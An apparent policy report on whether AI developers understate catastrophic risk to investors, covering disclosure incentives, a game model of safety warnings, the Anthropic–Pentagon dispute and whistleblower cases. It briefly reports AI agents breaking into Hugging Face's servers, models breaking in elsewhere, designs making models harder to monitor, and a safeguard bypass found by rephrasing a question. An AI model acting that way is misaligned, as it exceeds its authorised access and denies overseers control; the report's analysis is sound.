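Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long been skeptical of talk about catastrophe, and in 2017 he called it "pretty irresponsible." If Meta says little about extinction in its filings, that is consistent with what he says elsewhere. But Meta has also been vague about smaller harms. *Whose Risks Count?* found that Meta had added AI agents to its risk factors without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar wording in Alphabet's case.

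Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20% in 2024. SpaceX listed only in June 2026 and has not yet filed an annual report, so it falls outside all three studies. Fried reports that Anthropic may also pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, under a contract that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Musk persuaded governments to slow AI down, SpaceX might lose revenue from Anthropic, a competitor, as well as from its own models.

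OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, so investors can't yet compare it with what the company's leaders have said elsewhere. In 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI will also have many incidents to describe, since the databases in *Whose Risks Count?* link more to it than to any listed company except Alphabet.

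### How to tell understatement from other explanations

A company that is calm in its filings and alarming in its interviews may be understating the danger to investors or overstating it to everyone else. In a letter about superintelligence, the British minister Darren Jones described a similar range of opinion in the public debate, from fear of "the end of humanity" to suspicion of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The difference between filings and interviews could also come from lawyers' caution or honest disagreement among staff.

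The company's private forecasts would help most, along with a record of when its wording changed:

| Explanation | What private forecasts would show | When the public wording would change |
|---|---|---|
| Understatement to protect the share price | More danger than the company admits anywhere investors will look | Around share sales and funding rounds |
| Lawyers' caution | More danger than the filings suggest, but about as much as executives admit in interviews | When legal liability changes |
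| Disagreement among staff | A wide range of estimates | When people leave or new evidence persuades them |
| Overstatement for effect | Less danger than executives claim in interviews | When the company wants attention, recruits or favorable rules |

What Anthropic wrote about extinction is most consistent with lawyers' caution, because the company was most restrained in the document that carried the most liability. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic had sent the SEC a confidential draft by June. Amodei and Hubinger still spoke bluntly in September, when a company trying to protect its offering price would have had reason to keep them quiet.

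Disagreement among staff probably plays a part too. Suppose half of a developer's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 20%. The company could truthfully tell investors that some employees are concerned without revealing how many are or how high their estimates run. Publishing the range of answers from an anonymous staff survey would be more informative than that statement or one executive's estimate.

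Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the sacrifices the company would make for safety. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic overstates the danger to attract investors, though it might still exaggerate to politicians or to researchers it hopes to recruit. Decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying a profitable model because of a test result no outsider had seen, would be better evidence of its sincerity.

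The argument that developers deliberately understate risks is strongest where outsiders have the least information. Anthropic's leaders published their probability estimates, but the company withheld the evidence about its monitoring and about how fast its AI is improving itself. Its reasons may be good, but a company worried about its share price would give the same ones.

OpenAI's listing will allow a better test, because the company will have to publish its earlier drafts and the final prospectus. If a draft omits a failure that OpenAI already knew about, and the final version includes it only after the press has reported it, liability can't easily explain the change, since the same lawyers would have worked on both versions under the same law.

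## Penalties from rivals, governments and customers

A developer can lose money by warning of harm even if no shareholder minds the warning itself. In response, a competitor may speed up its research, officials may ban a product, or customers may cancel orders. All of these lower expected profits, so investors who expect them will lower the share price after a warning they would otherwise have ignored.

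### What a warning tells a rival

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing." Whatever Anthropic's motive, anyone who believed the warning also learned that the company had built a model that could find such weaknesses.

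Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, turns this problem into a game between two laboratories, a sender and a rival. It runs in this order:

1. The sender learns whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its own research is advanced, and what it would cost to validate and publish the evidence.
2. A sender with evidence either publishes a warning or stays silent. A sender without evidence can't warn.
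3. If there is a warning, outside defenders fix the weakness, which makes an accident less likely.
4. The rival, which can't see how advanced the sender is, either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the sender is ahead, which gives its rival a reason to hurry. But the warning also confirms a danger that makes hurrying riskier, because an accident would hurt both laboratories. If the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses more than a less advanced one because it has a lead to protect. This loss is like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, except that its size depends on what the rival infers.

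Ding's numerical example uses arbitrary units. A rival that accelerates after a warning gives up 6. It gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, so accelerating is worthwhile only if the chance that the sender is advanced exceeds 60%. Among senders with dangerous findings, 70% are advanced. A sender gains 4 by warning, partly because an accident would hurt it too and partly because it receives an outside reward. If the rival accelerates, the sender loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. The loss from publishing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

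If the rival never accelerated, every sender with a publishing cost below 4 would warn. Advanced senders would then issue 70% of the warnings, enough to make accelerating worthwhile for the rival. If the rival always accelerated, advanced senders would warn only if their publishing cost was below 1, and other senders only if theirs was below 3. Advanced senders would then issue only 44% of the warnings, too few to make accelerating worthwhile.

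The rival therefore accelerates after some warnings and not others, which economists call a mixed equilibrium. The probability *x* of accelerating has to leave exactly 60% of warnings coming from advanced senders:

0.7(4 − 3*x*) / [0.7(4 − 3*x*) + 0.3(4 − *x*)] = 0.6

*x* ≈ 0.61

At that rate, among senders with dangerous findings, 18% of the advanced ones publish them, compared with 28% of the others. So the developers with the most valuable leads are the most likely to hide a danger, even when they have the same evidence as other developers.

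### When rewarding a warning backfires

A larger reward leads to more warnings, including some from advanced senders that would otherwise have stayed silent. The rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters enough advanced senders from warning to keep their share of the warnings at 60%. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them from the same mix of laboratories, but would miss that each one had become more likely to make the rival accelerate.

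In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and the rival's acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make the world safer on balance if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. Ding's formulas give these results:

| Outside reward for warning | Dangerous findings that senders publish | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | Change in the overall chance of an accident |
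|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11% | −0.020 points |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 points |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 points |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 points |

With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model. The sender's only gain is then a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it. Since it pays to publish and may lose ground to its rival, it warns only if the repairs reduce the risk by more than the rival's acceleration adds. (With a gain this small, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof of a lead. Ding gives technical reasons for thinking it unstable.)

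The guarantee no longer holds if others compensate the sender for the warning, including through publicity. If Altman is right that warnings are good marketing, some of them may do more to speed up the race than to protect anyone. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the sender's customers while the rival's acceleration endangers other people.

The model doesn't include investors, but a market penalty would work like a negative reward. In the example, a sender that gets no reward gains only 0.75 by warning, so a penalty of that size would stop every laboratory from warning.

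Ding also considers a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't see. The channel protects slightly less well than a public warning, but adding it to the case with a reward of 3.25 cuts the chance of acceleration after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. But shareholders would not learn of dangers that developers reported in confidence.

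There is little evidence yet that AI developers behave this way. OpenAI expanded its program of trusted access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's April announcement, but the program had existed since February, and Ding says no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test scores, so OpenAI didn't need to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning. A better example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says it started work on the problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, though those rumors weren't a safety warning.

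The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have more reason than others to warn.

### Anthropic's warning about political backlash

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The prospectus does not name President Trump or his administration, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays Axios' view that the warning clearly alluded to them and that Anthropic had no plans to change its behavior.

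Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn criticism well before the company listed. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that the company opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed California's safety legislation. In October 2025 Amodei complained of an increase in inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions. He said in the same statement that annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so the criticism had not yet visibly hurt sales.

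### The fight with the Pentagon

A more serious dispute followed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei defended these limits in emails to officials and discussed the dangers in an essay and a newspaper interview.

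On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government gave several reasons. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon argued in a memorandum that officials could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

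Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two different laws, as Lawfare explained. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was the designation legal? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
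| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after the ban. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon can still lawfully choose another supplier.

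In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's practical worries. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad, which left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it. The majority held that the Pentagon had not excluded Anthropic for supporting more AI regulation.

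Lin had found some of the same evidence weaker. By her account, the limits on the military version were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals at one health agency in 2025 involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

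### Punished for warning, or for refusing?

Anthropic limited what a customer could do, publicly criticized that customer's position, and warned that the technology was dangerous. The limits clearly mattered, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term and Anthropic could have met it by signing. If Lin is right, the public criticism mattered too. There is much less sign that the Pentagon objected to warnings about AI as such. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when they met. Altman has also warned of extinction, yet the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI hours after the ban (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

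In practice, though, a limit on use can be hard to separate from a warning. Amodei wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons partly because he thought it wasn't reliable enough, and an honest supplier ought to tell a customer that. If he had said so but signed the contract anyway, the Pentagon would probably have kept buying. Anthropic was penalized for acting on its warning, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could keep talking about danger while selling without restrictions.

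An executive also can't know in advance which remarks will offend officials. Lin concluded in the order that the government's actions had chilled speech. The dispute is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's risk factor, which covers its positions on safety generally, than for the narrower claim that governments punish developers for telling investors about danger.

### The summer export controls

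On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers but kept its older ones available. According to Anthropic's account, as summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

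The alarm came from outside Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that researchers at Amazon found the flaw by rephrasing a question and took it to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. It may have been sincerely worried or seen a chance to slow a competitor. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House.

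The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions showed other developers what could happen if they published a similar flaw in their own models, although the restrictions were not a penalty for candor. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes a post by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who argued that unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk new models." Such controls could make companies equally slow to report flaws. But outsiders found this flaw soon after Fable 5's release, so Anthropic would have gained little by hiding it.

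### What customers do with bad news

Anthropic lost government customers in 2026. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, and eight other agencies issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The agencies were following a presidential directive, so their departure is weak evidence of how buyers react to disclosed risks.

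Private customers were free to leave Anthropic, but none seems to have publicly done so over an incident it disclosed. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the quarter when it disclosed three break-ins by its models. Mowshowitz blamed competition for the slowdown in growth, but the accounts would look the same whether customers quietly switched to OpenAI because of the break-ins or because they preferred OpenAI's model.

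The Pentagon dispute might also deter private buyers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers could delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. A company that sells to the military has reason to avoid a supplier the military has banned, whatever it thinks of AI safety.

Expert buyers may be more forgiving of a flaw than officials. After the June order, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that the usual response to a flaw is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Such customers may trust a supplier that reports its own flaws more than one that reports none, but the letter doesn't show that any of them bought more as a result.

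Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, explains why customers might pay for safety, though not enough. In Tsoy's economic model, a developer sells several competing businesses access to its AI. These might be travel agencies that want a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost if the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so a safer one is worth more to them. But they bargain over the fee, so the developer receives only part of that extra value.

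In an invented example, a safety improvement costs $200,000 and would save three agencies $100,000 each. If bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it earns $150,000 and doesn't make the improvement, even though the total savings would exceed the cost by $100,000. The developer would have even less reason to invest if customers couldn't tell how safe its model was. A careful developer could therefore charge more by publishing an honest record of failures, while a careless one would prefer to publish nothing. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and customers would have little reason to pay for protection against harms to strangers.

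SpaceX said in its prospectus that its chatbot, Grok, might offend users and advertisers, but it apparently did not mention the public hostility to AI that Anthropic planned to discuss in its own prospectus, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Both companies still sold their shares successfully.

### How the costs compare with a fall in the share price

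The sales that Anthropic has visibly lost are small for a company of its size. The Pentagon agreement could have brought in at most $200 million over two years, which is just over one day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The June suspension lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic would have taken in about $2.3 billion at its second-quarter rate. Most of its models stayed online, so if we assume, purely for illustration, that it lost a tenth of that revenue, the loss was about $230 million.

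Either event could cause a much larger loss by lowering Anthropic's valuation. A 1% fall from May's $965 billion valuation would have cost shareholders nearly $10 billion. A fall of that size would be reasonable if investors concluded that the government might switch off the company's best product again. But Anthropic raised money at a far higher valuation in November, after the appeals court had ruled against it. Its rapid growth may have outweighed investors' worries about the government.

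If a warning suggests that a developer is ahead of its rivals, the developer's shares could rise that day even though the warning has shortened its lead.

A vague warning of extinction exposes a developer to little risk of most of these penalties, because it gives rivals no evidence of a technical advance and officials no particular product to ban. Detailed evidence of a dangerous capability can provoke both rivals and officials.

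Anthropic's leaders have more protection from shareholders than from anyone else. According to the cover pages of its prospectus, a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who disliked a candid warning could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote the founders out. Neither arrangement stops the Commerce Department from restricting a model or OpenAI from starting a training run sooner.

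## Executives and employees who warned, and what happened to them

Anthropic's founders control enough votes to keep their jobs after a candid remark, but most people who know about a company's problems don't have that protection. Executives answer to a board, and researchers answer to executives. Many of them also hold shares that would lose value if a warning hurt the company, and they can all see what happened to people who spoke up earlier.

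### Six cases from other industries

These six warnings came from chief executives and senior managers outside the AI industry:

| Who warned | What they said, and to whom | Was it true? | What happened to them | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Ratner, head of the British jewelry chain Ratners, 1991 | Joked to an audience of business leaders that one of his products was "total crap" | It was certainly cheap | Left the company in November 1992 | Lost about £500 million in market value |
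| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, 2020 | Posted on Twitter that Tesla's share price was too high | The shares more than quadrupled by the end of the year | Kept his job | Shares fell 10% that day and recovered within a week |
| Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, 2004 | Warned the board that the bank's sales culture was dangerous | The bank nearly collapsed in 2008, though mainly for other reasons | Lost his job and received a settlement, reportedly of more than £500,000 | Needed a takeover and public money |
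| Angelo Mozilo, chief executive of the American mortgage lender Countrywide, 2006 | Called one type of its loans "toxic" in an internal email while praising its lending in public | The private version was | Settled a fraud case for $67.5 million and may never lead a public company again | Sold itself to Bank of America for a fraction of its peak value |
| James Burke, chief executive of Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Warned the public not to take Tylenol capsules after seven people died of poisoning | Yes | Stayed chief executive until 1989 | Spent over $100 million on a recall, then regained most of its lost customers |
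| Mark Fields, head of Ford's American business, 2006 | Told the chief executive and other managers that the launch of a new car was in trouble | Yes | Became chief executive in 2014 | Fixed the car |

Ratner's joke contained hardly any news, so news alone can't explain how much it cost his company. He was talking about a set of sherry glasses and a decanter that sold for £4.95, and shoppers could already see that it was cheap. If a newspaper had pointed this out, the share price would probably not have moved. But customers also learned that Ratner laughed at the presents he sold them, and many stopped buying. The speech can't account for the whole £500 million, though, because Britain was in a recession and Ratners had borrowed heavily to expand in the United States.

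Musk's post gave investors no new facts about Tesla's cars or its accounts. The S&P 500 fell 2.8% that day, so if Tesla's shares normally moved one for one with the market, their abnormal return was about −7.5%. Some of that drop may have been a reaction to his other posts, which announced that he was selling his possessions and complained about pandemic restrictions. In October 2013, Reed Hastings of Netflix wrote to shareholders that "euphoria" was lifting the stock. The shares fell about 9% the next day, and he ran the company for nine more years. Investors seem to penalize this kind of candor, but a successful founder can keep his job afterward.

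Moore had much less power. HBOS hired the accounting firm KPMG to examine his complaints, and KPMG found no merit in them. James Crosby, the chief executive who dismissed him, denied punishing him for speaking up. The settlement kept Moore quiet until February 2009, when he told a parliamentary committee what had happened. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the next day. Moore was right that HBOS was growing recklessly, but taking his advice might not have saved the bank. He had worried most about how branches sold products to ordinary customers, while most of the bank's losses came from loans to companies.

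Mozilo comes closest to the kind of executive this report is about, one who is alarmed in private and cheerful in front of investors. He wrote to colleagues in September 2006 that Countrywide was "flying blind" on how one of its main types of mortgage would perform if house prices fell. The SEC accused him of misleading investors and of making nearly $140 million by selling shares while he knew of the danger. He settled in 2010 without admitting or denying the charges, and prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation a few months later.

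Staying quiet may have paid him well. Others paid much of the $67.5 million settlement, and even if he had paid all of it, he would have kept more than half of the $140 million. He would have made some of that money anyway, since honest disclosure would have lowered the share price without reducing it to zero. The SEC could bring the case only because he had put his doubts in dated emails and the mortgages then went bad. An AI executive who privately expects a catastrophe might leave similar emails, but a court could not wait for the catastrophe to find out whether the executive was right.

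Burke is the best example of a leader who benefited from warning about harm. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market dropped from about 35% to 8% after the poisonings, then recovered most of that loss within a year. In 2000 President Clinton gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. But newspapers were already reporting the deaths, and someone had poisoned the capsules after they left the factory, so the company could warn customers without revealing a secret or admitting a mistake.

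In 2006, Ford's new chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked his managers to mark each project green, yellow or red at a weekly meeting. They marked everything green, although Ford was on its way to losing more than $12 billion that year. When Mark Fields, one of the managers, marked the launch of a new car red because of a fault in its tailgate, colleagues expected him to lose his job. Mulally applauded, and other managers soon began to report problems too. The fault was easy to admit, though, because engineers could confirm and repair it within weeks, and Mulally, who had only just arrived, was not to blame for it. Fields later became chief executive himself, and Ford's board replaced him in 2017 after a long slide in the share price.

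### Why famous cases mislead

People remember warnings that ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 managers give their superiors bad news and 20 are fired for it. Newspapers report half of the 20 firings but only one in 200 of the other cases. Readers would then hear about ten managers who were fired and five who were not, and might conclude that two-thirds of candid managers get fired, when the true figure is 2%.

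Other cases never become public because the manager accepted money in return for silence, as Moore did at first, or decided not to speak. Warnings that turned out to be wrong are also forgotten, which makes the people who warn look wiser as a group than they are.

Studies of earnings warnings found only weak signs that chief executives lose their jobs for giving them. Employees who expose fraud do much worse. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 large American corporate frauds and found that, in 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, pushed to resign or stripped of responsibilities. The sample contains only frauds that became public, and it relies partly on the employees' own accounts. But the difference makes sense, because earnings warnings are part of a chief executive's job, while an employee who reports fraud accuses colleagues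 of a crime.

### A critical paper from OpenAI's own board

In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and Georgetown University researcher, published a paper with two colleagues about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They wrote that one way is to give something up, as Anthropic did when it held back its chatbot Claude. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared to set off elsewhere. According to press reports, Sam Altman complained that the paper could hurt OpenAI while regulators were investigating it, and he explored ways to remove Toner from the board.

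On November 17 the board dismissed Altman instead, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the sale might have collapsed without him. Altman returned within five days. Toner lost her board seat but kept her job at Georgetown, and the company went ahead with the share sale.

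The evidence is mixed on whether investors punished a director for caring about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired reported in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of product safety, the pace of development or anything the company had told investors. The paper was one grievance in a larger quarrel. Still, the outcome showed that a board's legal powers can have little effect when staff and investors both stand to lose money. OpenAI's directors answered to a nonprofit and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't keep him out.

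Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish work about the dangers of human-level AI. He said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not comment.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the stake he risked at nearly $2 million.

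Terms like these can cost an employee far more than a market penalty would. If a warning lowered the share price by 3%, someone with $2 million in shares would lose $60,000. Under OpenAI's terms, the same person could have lost the whole $2 million. The threat to cancel shares also affects only the person thinking of giving a warning, whereas a fall in the share price affects every shareholder a little.

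The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox then found his signature on related company documents. Within a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's earned shares.

Kokotajlo's warning about the contract led to a quick result because anyone could read the contract and OpenAI had to defend it or drop it. His other warning, that the company was close to building human-level AI and unready for the consequences, was a judgment that nobody could check, and OpenAI carried on as before. Neither warning seemed to deter investors, who put in another $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion.

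In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

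### Jacob Coxon resigned, and Evan Hubinger stayed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, but Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

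Anthropic took nothing away from Coxon, who left after four months, two months before he would have earned his first shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Leaving without shares made his warning more believable, since he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," as he put it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so he would have lost money on those shares if investors had taken him seriously.

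Much of what Coxon said was about other people's beliefs, and two colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who had just posted his own estimate of the chance of extinction, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Their statements don't establish whether those beliefs are right. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

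Hubinger and Marks both posted while working for Anthropic, and there is no sign that the company punished either of them. They had revealed no secrets, and Dario Amodei had publicly given similar estimates for years. Dismissing them would also have drawn far more attention to their posts while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Their cases do not show that Anthropic would be as tolerant of an employee who published test results without permission.

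Anthropic lost little that outsiders can measure. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but ten weeks later Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had led investors to expect. The resignation seems to have had more effect on what the companies said and did. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on October 5 alongside representatives of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

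### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

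The researchers replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in | OpenAI gave him this reason in person and not in writing. He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation |
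| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end the access, and it failed to. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor | He discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

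They also denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about a design that supposedly made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for such designs.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have done his job in good faith and still told METR something that OpenAI had not cleared. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule against people whose work had become inconvenient while ignoring the same conduct in others. An outsider would need three things to judge how far each account is true: the rules as they stood in the summer, the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and some idea of how the company treats employees who mishandle information unrelated to safety. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing a personnel file, but the dispute remains unresolved without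 more information from the company.

No published account ties the dismissals to investors, but OpenAI may have had a motive. It was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars at the time, and a report that it could no longer monitor its best model might well have worried potential investors.

Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know the reason for it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI had to guess "where the line is." They feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR. It did not, and in mid-November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

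OpenAI had earlier dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later gave an account much like Balesni's. He said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI's real complaint was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI disputed this. He then started an investment fund based on his view that AI would advance quickly, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

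Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

However, large numbers of OpenAI's staff can evidently criticize the pace of AI development. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people, and a petition reveals no secrets. Like Hubinger, the signatories were offering an opinion, whereas Korbak and Balesni were dealing with technical details that outsiders could have checked. A company has the strongest reasons, good and bad, to control those details.

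### What the laws protect

American whistleblower law consists of many separate rules, each with its own limits. Four existing rules and one proposal matter most to people who work for AI developers:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies and some of their contractors | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
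| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of any company | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
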